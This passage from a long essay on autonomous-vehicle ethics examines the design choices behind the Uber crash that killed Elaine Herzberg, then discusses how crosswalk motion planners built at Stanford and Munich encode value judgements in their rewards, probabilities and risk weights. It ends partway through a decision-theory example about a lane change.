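The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

### Forgotten positions and missing crosswalks

Each time the class changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with no past. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, when she was walking towards the car's lane. Discarding her earlier positions was an engineering error. A developer might defend it by saying that a new class sometimes means a new object, but that defence is about accuracy, and nobody's values favour a worse prediction of where a person is going. Uber later kept the positions when the class changed, and the NTSB mentions no drawback.

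Another error, though a more complicated one, was that the software didn't assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual document from the same investigation, the software could still predict a path from a person's observed speed, but only if it continually classified that person as a pedestrian. It never did so with Herzberg.

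Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere between junctions. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company trained them to expect more. But its software made no allowance for people crossing between junctions.

Even someone who thinks that jaywalkers deserve less protection would want the software to predict where they are going. Arizona law requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, so someone could try to defend software that doesn't predict this with the value judgement that perhaps these pedestrians should bear the risk. But state law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, and the NTSB records no such defence from Uber.

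A trade-off does appear once the software can make that prediction. A car that expected everyone on the pavement to cross would slow down constantly for people waiting for a bus. Someone has to decide how likely a crossing must be before the car slows, and how much it should slow.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 *g*), or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took control. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

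If the danger remained after that second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but did not brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Visual Expert, a commentator's website, calls the delay "a feature, not a bug", and that seems right, because it was a deliberate response to a problem that the developers couldn't yet solve by improving detection.

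Needless hard braking can hurt people too. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed a needless stop, but a developer could reasonably worry about making rear-end crashes more common.

Comfort is a weaker reason. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays the journalist Timothy Lee's point that needless braking makes the ride less comfortable for passengers. It also reports that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year. But Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test vehicles in November 2017, so on the night of the collision the only person whose comfort was at stake was an employee.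 (The same article repeats a claim by two anonymous Uber sources that the company had made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. That claim doesn't appear in the final report.)

A shorter delay therefore gives more protection to real pedestrians but causes more needless stops. Uber later tested the effect of delays of less than a second before removing the delay altogether. A developer can use such tests to measure how many needless stops each tenth of a second prevents but, as with the detection threshold, not to determine how many are worth accepting to protect one pedestrian.

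The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. But it objected that the delay reduced safety, particularly when combined with a design that prevented hard braking once a collision had become unavoidable.

That refusal is harder to defend than the delay. By then the software had spent a second checking the hazard, and on the same evidence it would have braked hard if that could have prevented the collision entirely. A slower impact can be the difference between injury and death. Reducing an impact is arguably worth less than preventing it, which might justify requiring stronger evidence, but I doubt that any plausible comparison of harms would justify a complete ban on hard braking in such cases, and the ban comes close to being an error on any reasonable values.

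In Herzberg's case, though, the ban made little difference once the delay had ended, because 0.2 seconds is too short to lose much speed. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking and had only 1.2 seconds left when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop and had about 22, which left almost no margin for the brakes' response time. Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her, but removing the limits on braking as well might have. Those limits were part of the same trade-off between needless violent stops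 and late responses to real people.

### The factory brakes and the operator

The Volvo's built-in emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems.

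Volvo simulated the collision with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Without any action by the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The result may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and the car was travelling at about the top speed the pedestrian function was designed for. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a broadly similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

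Given the radar conflict, switching off one system was a reasonable temporary measure, but the NTSB criticised Uber for doing so without replacing everything the Volvo system could do. After the collision, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between braking commands, so the conflict was solvable. Choosing whether to solve it before testing, or to test sooner with less protection for people on the road, meant weighing the company's progress against other people's safety, which requires a value judgement. This is only indirect evidence for the argument about decision rules, because it concerns when a car is fit for testing rather than how it should respond to uncertainty.

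Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limits. Its rules required her to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the collision. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to avoid hitting her.

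The case for the one-second delay depends heavily on how reliably that operator takes over. Suppose, for illustration, that operators take over in 99 real emergencies out of 100. Withholding the brakes then leaves one pedestrian in a hundred unprotected. If operators are looking away a third of the time, and emergencies come at random moments, the figure is about 33 in a hundred. Someone who valued needless stops and pedestrian deaths exactly as Uber did could accept the delay on the first assumption and find it indefensible on the second.

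Uber had reason to doubt the first assumption. Research had long found that people monitor automation badly, and do worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, yet it rarely reviewed footage from the cameras it had installed in the cars. This looks like a plain error, since checking the footage would have cost little and protected the public and the testing programme.

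Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two operators. Uber moved to one after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, and said that the change allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber faced a trade-off between doing more testing with the same staff and having a second person watch the road. It treated this as an operational decision, but the people most exposed to the additional risk were outside the car and had no say in it.

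### Whether better software would have removed the problem

An engineer could reply that all this concerns an immature system. If the software had recognised Herzberg early, the car would have slowed down and nobody would have needed to balance false alarms against misses.

For this collision, the reply is largely right. Uber simulated the same circumstances with software from September 2018. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the collision. Stopping from 44 mph in 88 metres requires a deceleration of about 2.2 metres per second squared, less than a third of Uber's limit for hard braking, so the emergency rules would not have applied. Uber was testing its own revised software on the case that had prompted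 the revision, but the result is believable because the NTSB's timeline shows that the sensors picked up the necessary information in time.

Uber also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. At Uber's maximum braking, and ignoring the time the brakes take to reach it, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can wait for better evidence and still stop in time. The result doesn't show that Uber could have removed the delay at 45 mph without more needless braking. Uber achieved part of the improvement by accepting slower journeys, which is one way of settling the trade-off.

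Better software also cannot give four seconds' warning of someone who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. It makes hard cases rarer, which matters a great deal to the people who would otherwise be hit, but developers will still need a rule for the uncertain objects that remain. In March 2018, Uber's developers had to choose a rule for the software they had. They could have tested it at lower speeds or kept it off public roads, and the prospect of better software gave them no reason to prefer one option to another.

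### What followed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and cameras that sounded an alert when the operator in the driver's seat looked away. Volvo's automatic braking system stayed enabled. Uber's software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it braked hard even when this would only reduce an impact. Uber also let braking build up four times as fast.

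The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. At the time of the collision, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

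Visual Expert correctly objects that this list omits the driving system itself, but the NTSB's separate findings criticise the software's limits on emergency braking and Uber's failure to manage its known weaknesses. The agency also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer acquired Uber's self-driving unit after the investigation, and the agency closed the recommendation in April 2024.

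Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. No criminal trial therefore examined the one-second delay or the people who chose it.

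## A crosswalk hidden by a parked vehicle and the planner's cost function

Uber's software in Tempe had one set of rules for ordinary driving and another for emergencies, and it detected the emergency too late. Another kind of planner estimates the probability that a pedestrian is present and uses that estimate to calculate the best speed several times a second. This approach is roughly in line with Richard Jeffrey's reply to Rudner. It also seems to avoid the normative judgement, because the developers would specify only what the vehicle should achieve and leave the speed to optimisation.

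Engineers at Stanford University built such a planner for a crosswalk hidden by another vehicle, and they were open about the values involved. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that human drivers balance safety, legality and mobility. The team tested its speed controller on an experimental car on a closed course. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a preliminary version, tested only in simulation, and gives its numbers.

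### How the planner works

The simulation uses a two-lane road modelled on a street on the Stanford campus. A large parked vehicle blocks the view of a crosswalk and may be hiding someone who is crossing. A separate controller steers the car round the parked vehicle, so the planner only chooses the car's speed.

Thornton's planner treats the approach to the crosswalk as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The model has five parts.

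- The states are the situations the car might be in. Each combines the car's speed, its position along a 60-metre path and whether a pedestrian is crossing, which gives roughly 2,600 combinations.
- The actions are eleven settings from 0% to 100% of the desired speed.
- The observations are the amount of road the sensors cannot see and whether a detector reports someone crossing.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
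- The reward gives a number of points, positive or negative, for being in a state and taking an action there.

The planner never knows for certain which state it is in, so it keeps a belief, which is a credence for every possible state. After each action it updates the belief by the formula

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*).

The sum over all old states *s* gives the predicted probability of the new state *s*′ after action *a*. The planner then multiplies this by *O*, the probability of observing *o* in that state, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

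Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner's credence that a pedestrian is in the crosswalk is 0.10. While the parked vehicle hides most of the crosswalk, the detector would miss a pedestrian there 90% of the time. If it reports nobody, the credence falls only slightly, to (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 1), or about 0.09, ignoring false alarms and any movement. A few metres further on, most of the crosswalk is visible and the detector would miss a pedestrian only 20% of the time. If it still reports nobody, the credence drops to about 0.02.

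The starting credence matters too. Thornton's planner begins with a uniform belief, which makes a pedestrian as likely as not, however busy the crosswalk is. Evidence from the scene could improve this estimate. Under guidance from the National Academies, a driver approaching a crosswalk hidden by a stopped vehicle should assume that the vehicle has stopped for a pedestrian. A parked vehicle is much weaker evidence that anyone is crossing. Developers could build this difference into the planner without making any value judgement.

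The solution of a POMDP is a policy, which assigns an action to every possible belief. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted, so solving a POMDP means applying the expected-value rule to a series of decisions.

Finding the exact optimum is usually infeasible, so Thornton uses an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, whatever the car does. As a result, the planner assigns no value to creeping forward for a better view. Thornton defends the approximation on the ground that the car's actions don't gather information. That is doubtful here, because driving forward lets the car see more of what is behind the parked vehicle. This is a modelling error that can be corrected without an ethical judgement.

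In the simulation, Thornton compared the POMDP planner with an ideal system that was given the pedestrian's position, and with a simple formula that reduced speed as the hidden area grew. When the pedestrian was out of sight, the ideal system yielded. Under the simple formula, the car slowed but then sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP planner slowed to about 2 metres per second and got stuck behind the parked vehicle, because at that speed the steering controller's lookahead distance was too short to find a way round.

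Thornton calls this too conservative. Getting stuck is a fault by anyone's standards, and it came partly from how two pieces of software worked together. If the car had instead crept past at 2 metres per second, whether it was too slow would have depended on how much the delay mattered compared with the risk to the pedestrian.

### From values to rewards

The Stanford group chose the reward using value-sensitive design, in which designers ask whom a technology affects, what those people value and where the values conflict, then turn the answers into engineering requirements. In *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019) name passengers, pedestrians and other vehicles as the stakeholders at a crosswalk. They report that the reward in Thornton's doctoral thesis is the sum of four terms.

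| Reward term | Behaviour it encourages | Who mainly benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legality | Stopping when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk | Pedestrians, and anyone who relies on the law |
| Safety | Stopping when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk | Pedestrians |
| Efficiency | Driving fast when no pedestrian is there | Passengers and the traffic behind |
| Smoothness | Avoiding abrupt changes in acceleration | Passengers |

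Because the cost function adds the safety and efficiency terms, a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh some loss of safety. The size of each term determines how large that gain must be.

The preliminary planner gains 100 points for reaching the end of its path, loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and loses 5 for exceeding 6 metres per second when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing. Thornton describes this last penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the penalty for a collision, but the listed values include no separate collision penalty, and 5 is a tenth of 50. The reward for completing the path is twice the penalty for one failure to yield. If the planner subtracts the 50 points at every time step in which the car fails to yield, a longer violation loses more points, but the total then depends on how many steps the programmer sets per second.

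The reward includes no penalty for delay, so any reason to hurry comes from discounting. Suppose a car can finish its path now or wait one step and then finish with the crosswalk certainly clear. If *p* is the credence that someone is crossing, finishing now has an expected reward of 100 − 50*p*. Waiting is worth 100*d*, where *d* is the per-step discount factor, so the car should wait when *p* is greater than 2 × (1 − *d*). With a discount factor of 0.95, it waits if the chance of a pedestrian is above 10%. With 0.99, it waits if the chance is above 2%. Programmers often choose a discount factor to make the calculation converge, but here it also determines how likely a pedestrian must be before the car delays its passengers.

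One could object to including a failure to yield in the cost function at all, since the law doesn't let drivers hit a pedestrian however much time it would save. Thornton's (2018) thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, distinguishes mathematical constraints that a plan must satisfy from costs that it should minimise. It matches constraints with deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules and duties, and costs with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. It also uses virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to help motivate the relative weights of path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law.

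Treating the duty to yield as a constraint works well when the pedestrian is visible. When she may be hidden, the constraint has to set a limit on the probability of failing to yield. If the limit is zero, the car cannot pass the parked vehicle until it has seen the whole crosswalk. Someone has to choose any higher limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Unlike a cost, the limit cannot be traded against saved time, but choosing it requires the same kind of justification.

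In *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) tried the method on 16 people from the industry, most of them engineers. Working in groups, the participants had to decide what a car should do on a road with a 25 mph speed limit when it is 100 feet from a crosswalk and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out. They received stopping distances, injury curves and California's law on crosswalks.

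At the speed limit, a comfortable stop at 2 metres per second squared takes about 31 metres, slightly more than the 100 feet (30.5 metres) available. The car would have to brake at once, and in 80 approaches out of 100 nobody would step out. If it waits one second to see what the pedestrian does, it has about 19 metres left and must brake at more than 3 metres per second squared in the 20 approaches where the pedestrian steps out. That is harder on the passengers and leaves less margin for a wet road or a slow reaction. None of the documents the groups received specifies how to weigh 80 unnecessary stops against 20 sharper ones.

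The groups in the workshop worked through lists of stakeholders, their goals and the tensions between them. They were then given three ways to resolve a tension: dissolve it (for instance, with a footbridge), satisfy both values in part, or prioritize one over the other. Participants liked the method and thought they could use parts of it at work. But they complained that it gave them no logical way to narrow the list of stakeholders, and Millar and colleagues state that it contains no formulas for answering ethical questions.

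AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) recommends a related approach, in which developers collect scenarios where values conflict and use them to refine a hierarchy of values. Both methods are good at finding conflicts a team might overlook, such as the one between a pedestrian's mobility and a passenger's, but the team still has to rank the values itself.

### What tuning settles

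Engineers might hope to find the weights by testing. Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) did this for a later POMDP planner, combined with automatic emergency braking, in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*. They simulated pedestrian scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, with cars approaching at 50 km/h. They added three scenarios in which no braking was necessary, to expose a system that was too cautious.

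| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Mean speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| POMDP planner alone | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
| Both together | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

With emergency braking alone, the car didn't slow until a pedestrian appeared, which was sometimes too late to avoid a collision. The planner slowed the car before the hidden area and avoided every collision. Adding emergency braking to the planner let the car pass the obstacle faster, still without a collision. If optimisation finds a faster option that is equally safe and comfortable, developers can adopt it without settling any dispute about values.

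The table doesn't settle which of the two collision-free systems is better, because one is 2.5 km/h faster and the other never needs an emergency stop. It also doesn't show how bad it is to pass an obstacle slowly when nobody is behind it. Someone who cared enough about speed could even prefer emergency braking alone, though that preference would be appalling at these collision rates. But the scenarios are much more dangerous than an ordinary street, where a pedestrian steps out on very few approaches and the extra caution would prevent far fewer collisions per hour of delay.

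Schratter and colleagues chose the settings that gave no collisions and the highest mean speed. The planner maximises expected reward, but they chose its settings by a different rule. They first required success in every tested scenario, however rare, and only then considered speed. This resembles maximin applied to the test set, so the result depends heavily on which scenarios the set contains. The hidden pedestrian in the tests walks at 5 km/h, and the planner assumes that no pedestrian moves faster than 7.2 km/h. It therefore treats a child who runs out faster than that as impossible, which makes the model's cap on pedestrian speed a de minimis rule.

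They also tuned the probability that a pedestrian appears from behind the obstacle. This is surprising, because a probability is supposed to describe the street. A higher setting slowed the car and reduced collisions, so it could have much the same effect as a larger penalty for hitting someone. In the simplest case the two are interchangeable. A probability of 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of 40,000 give an expected penalty of 4, and so do a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a penalty of 4,000. A developer who wants a cautious car can exaggerate the probability or raise the penalty, and nobody could tell from the car's behaviour which she had done.

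Anyone defending the setting needs to know whether it is an estimate or a judgement about how much protection pedestrians deserve, because a traffic survey can show only an estimate to be wrong. If the setting is a judgement, an engineer who later replaces it with the measured rate may unintentionally make the car less cautious.

Another normative choice in this planner arose from the need to save computing time. The model handles one pedestrian, because including several at once would make the number of states enormous. For several pedestrians, Schratter and colleagues calculate each action's expected utility separately for each person, and the planner chooses the action whose lowest utility is highest. This is maximin applied across people instead of possible worlds. The car would drive the same way for five children behind a van as for one, if each faced the same risk, whereas adding up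 the utilities would make it more cautious for five. Philosophers disagree about whether the number of people at risk should count, and this approximation leaves it out of the planner's decision.

Kapania and colleagues instead used a controller with four modes, for driving normally, yielding, braking hard and speeding up. It must wait until a pedestrian begins to cross before yielding, which they classed as an efficiency requirement. In 1,500 simulated crossings, half with each method, both their controller and their version of Thornton's planner kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. Thornton's planner slowed down even for people who were waiting for the car to pass, because it allowed for the chance that they would not wait.

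For a visible pedestrian, the simpler controller saved time with no measured loss of safety. But the speed limit in these simulations was only 4.5 metres per second, at which a car braking at 9 metres per second squared stops in just over a metre. Waiting for the crossing to begin avoided needless slowing for visible pedestrians, but if a parked vehicle hid the crosswalk, the same requirement would give a pedestrian no protection until she emerged and the car could see her.

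Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that finding the morally important choices in an autonomous vehicle requires understanding this mathematics, particularly the value functions. The Stanford planners support this, but the reward is not the only such choice in them. The discount factor, the starting belief, the model's limit on walking speed, the method for combining several pedestrians and the choice of test scenarios also affect how the car treats someone it can't see. Some of them mix a question of fact with a question of value, and optimisation does not determine any of them.

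### Ethics in ordinary driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, deserve more attention than trolley problems. His first reason is that designers have to specify exactly what the car will do, whereas a human driver can manage with a vague intention to be careful. His second is that the same instructions govern a very large number of journeys.

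A car that covers the last 30 metres before the crosswalk at 6 metres per second instead of 10 takes two seconds longer. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, it can stop in 3.6 metres instead of 10. One passenger would hardly notice the delay, but over a million approaches it adds up to about 556 hours. In at least one of those approaches, there will probably be a pedestrian whom the car can avoid only with the shorter stopping distance. The engineer who sets the speed at 6 metres per second in the software decides for everybody how much delay to accept in order to reduce that risk, a trade-off that a human driver can make for a lifetime without ever stating it.

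Himmelreich also objects that trolley problems invite a moral answer where a political one may be needed. People who share a road disagree about how to balance safety against mobility, and a philosopher's view of the correct balance doesn't give a manufacturer the authority to impose it. Likewise, even if the weights in the Stanford reward were ideal, pedestrians near the crosswalk could reasonably ask who had chosen those weights. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think* similarly argues that the technology doesn't determine which value to prioritise.

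Goodall, who placed the ethical question in the seconds before a crash, has proposed replacing the trolley problem with risk management, in which designers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each event would be, and choose how to reduce or distribute the risk. This suits the hidden crosswalk much better than a choice between two certain deaths, because it covers slowing down and harms that will probably never happen.

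In Goodall's account, risk management still has ethical dimensions, although other industries practise it routinely and its methods for estimating probabilities are worth borrowing. Like the expected-value rule, the usual measure of risk, probability multiplied by harm, does not account for who bears it. A risk manager would also have to decide how many seconds of delay at the crosswalk are worth a given reduction in a stranger's chance of being hit.

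### Confining ethics to conflicts

Katherine Evans and colleagues would draw the boundary more narrowly. Their 2020 article on ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles proposes Ethical Valence Theory, in which each road user has a moral claim on how the vehicle behaves, and the claims differ in strength, or valence. When the vehicle cannot satisfy every claim, it has to choose the action that best mitigates them. The theory does not specify which moral position should govern the choice, so that researchers can put different positions into the software and find out which ones people accept.

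Evans, Nelson de Moura, Raja Chatila and Stéphane Chauvier develop this in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. They question whether a car that follows such instructions should be called an artificial moral agent, and their method uses only parameters that people have fixed in advance. They confine ethical deliberation to situations where several people's claims conflict, typically because harm to someone is unavoidable. The rest of driving then requires only following the traffic rules and planning competently.

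Restricting moral deliberation to rare conflicts has practical attractions. A vehicle that weighed moral claims before each change of speed would be slow and hard to test, and most driving decisions, such as keeping to the lane on an empty road, involve no conflict between people. The restriction also keeps contested rankings of people out of everyday driving.

The hidden crosswalk is difficult for the proposal because no pedestrian has appeared yet. The passengers would like to save two seconds, and a pedestrian, if there is one, has an interest in the car going slowly. If the vehicle recognises a claim only when it detects the claimant, it registers no conflict and keeps its usual speed. It starts to weigh the claims only when a pedestrian has stepped out and a collision is unavoidable. By then, the speed chosen a few seconds earlier has ruled out stopping in time, which was the best option.

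Evans and colleagues could reply that the pedestrian's claim exists before anyone detects her. That seems right, as it does for a person below a carelessly thrown brick whom the thrower hasn't seen. But if possible pedestrians have claims, and passengers have a claim to get where they are going, then these claims conflict at every parked van, and ethical deliberation would no longer be confined to rare emergencies. One could rule that a passenger's claim to two seconds is too trivial to count against a pedestrian's claim to life. But the car would then have to crawl past every obstruction, unless the risk to the pedestrian can also be small enough to ignore.

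A better reply is that "without ethics" describes only the car, which does no moral thinking of its own, and not the people who set its parameters. A speed rule for hidden crosswalks could be one of those parameters, chosen by designers or legislators after thorough deliberation. On that reading, the proposal is consistent with the argument that choosing the rule is normative. It gives good reason to keep moral reasoning out of the vehicle's software while the car is moving, but it can't show that people wrote the software's ordinary driving rules without making moral choices.

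### Ethical principles as terms in the planner

Researchers in Munich took the opposite approach and put the ethics into the planner's calculations for all driving. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), describe a planner that estimates the risk each possible path would impose on each road user. It takes account of both the probability of a collision and the severity of the likely harm, and combines five principles:

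- minimise the total risk;
- give priority to the person who would be worst off;
- treat people equally;
- take account of who is responsible for the risk;
- keep every risk below an acceptable maximum.

The planner doesn't have to wait for a dilemma, because it can compare these risks for any set of paths.

The principles can lead to different choices, as an invented example shows. A car can pass close to a parked van, which exposes a possible pedestrian to 6 units of risk and an oncoming cyclist to none, or it can move out, which reduces the pedestrian's risk to 3 but exposes the cyclist to 4. Passing close has the lower total risk, 6 against 7. Moving out is better for whoever is worst off, since it lowers the highest individual risk from 6 to 4. It also spreads the risk more equally, with a difference of 1 between the two people instead of 6.

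Suppose the planner adds up these three measures, with a weight of 1 for the total, 0.2 for the worst-off person and 0.1 for inequality. Passing close then costs 7.8 and moving out costs 7.9, so the car passes close. If the developer raises the weight for inequality to 0.2, the costs become 8.4 and 8.0, and the car moves out. Both versions include all three principles, so someone told only that the car "considers equality" could not predict whether it would move out.

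Geisslinger and his co-authors examined the planner's behaviour in selected situations and in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Such simulations can show how a set of weights distributes risk, including effects that would be hard to guess from the formula. They can't show that the distribution is fair without a standard of fairness from outside the simulation. The principles are consistent with recommendations from a European Commission expert group, which gives them more standing than one laboratory's preferences. But a principle such as equal treatment is compatible with many different weights.

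*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, treats ethics and risk together in its title. This is more accurate than picturing an ordinary planner with an ethical module attached, because the risk estimates that go into the five principles already contain judgements. To put a broken leg and a death on one scale of harm, somebody has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death. Applying the responsibility principle requires deciding whether a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has brought the risk on herself, and whether that is equally true of a six-year-old. And since a parked car imposes the least risk, any useful planner must also give some weight to making progress, which may appear in the code as an ordinary term for speed.

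The five principles can protect only the people the planner includes in its calculation. If the software has no estimate for someone behind the van, her risk is missing from the total, she can't be the worst-off person, and the planner doesn't compare her treatment with anyone else's. In the invented example, if the planner leaves out the possible pedestrian, passing close to the van looks perfect on every principle because the calculated risk to everyone is zero.

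Later work in Munich included hidden pedestrians in the planner's calculation. In *Toward Safer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Rainer Trauth, Korbinian Moller and Johannes Betz estimate the harm that might come to pedestrians in areas the sensors can't see, and have the planner keep it below a maximum that developers set in advance and can adjust. Besides choosing the maximum, the developers must make assumptions about where people might emerge and how likely they are to do so. Underestimating that likelihood has the same effect as setting the maximum too high.

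An explicit ethics term therefore usefully makes part of the normative choice visible. A regulator can ask why the weight for inequality is 0.1, or request simulations with 0.2, whereas a network trained on examples may have no such number to inspect. But a regulator who has checked the terms labelled as ethical may wrongly assume the rest of the software is neutral. At a hidden crosswalk, the assumed number of pedestrians and the reward for speed can change the car's behaviour as much as any of the five principles.

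## Changing lanes past a stumbling pedestrian and whether decision theory can settle the rule

The Stanford and Munich planners both need a rule for combining probabilities with harms. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, compares such rules in general, so an engineer might reasonably ask decision theorists which one to use. Lundgren rejects this division of labour, in which moral philosophers evaluate the outcomes and decision theorists supply the rule. Under that division, choosing the rule might still involve a norm of rationality, but it would not require ethics.

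### Dividing the work

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids gave a reason to doubt this arrangement in a 2016 article on whether the trolley problem can guide vehicle design. In a passage that Keeling quotes, they call reasoning about risk "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". A risk of harm is not itself a harm, and a conclusion about one need not hold for the other. Krügel and Uhl give an example in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024). A utilitarian prefers one certain death to two, but she need not prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two, because utilitarianism is compatible with several ways of evaluating uncertain events.

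Nyholm and Smids also observe that a bystander at the trolley's switch must decide at once, while a car's designers decide long beforehand. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, adds that the designers therefore can't excuse their choice by saying they had to make it quickly. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, returned to the question of whether the comparison with the trolley problem helps.

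Keeling's reply uses the same model of worlds, acts, credences and utilities as his example of a pedestrian who may step into the road. In a case without risk, there is no uncertainty about which world is actual, so the car only has to compare the utilities in that world.

Keeling concludes that trolley cases bear only on the utility function. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and the car can brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. If braking is permissible, harm cannot be the only thing that matters, and the utility function should distinguish killing from letting die. This conclusion holds whether or not the outcomes are certain.

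This is a good defence of trolley cases, but it does not solve a further problem that Keeling acknowledges, which is how to reason about utilities across worlds. Thoma objects that moral philosophers often leave this problem to decision theorists alone, and cites Keeling's remarks as an example. The criticism is a little harsh on Keeling, who separates the decision rule from the utility function but does not claim that ethics has no bearing on the rule. It does apply to anyone who uses his model to assign the utility function to moral philosophers and the decision rule to decision theorists.

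The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a similar order of work. He would first ask which acts would be wrong if we knew all the facts, and then how to respond to risk, which he thought less fundamental. Davnall rejects this order, using Barbara Fried's example of a city considering whether to build a sports stadium. Any large construction project might kill a worker, but asking whether sport is worth a worker's life does not help the city decide how much to spend on safety, a question that does not arise if the deaths are assumed to be certain. Likewise, anyone who drives past a parked van faster than walking pace accepts some chance of killing a hidden child to save a passenger a few seconds, though nobody would accept the child's certain death for that.

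### One lane change

Thoma tests the division of labour with a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car is in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. It is approaching a person stumbling at the side of the road, while a car with two people in it comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person will trip into its path and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

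| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 0.003 | 0.002 |
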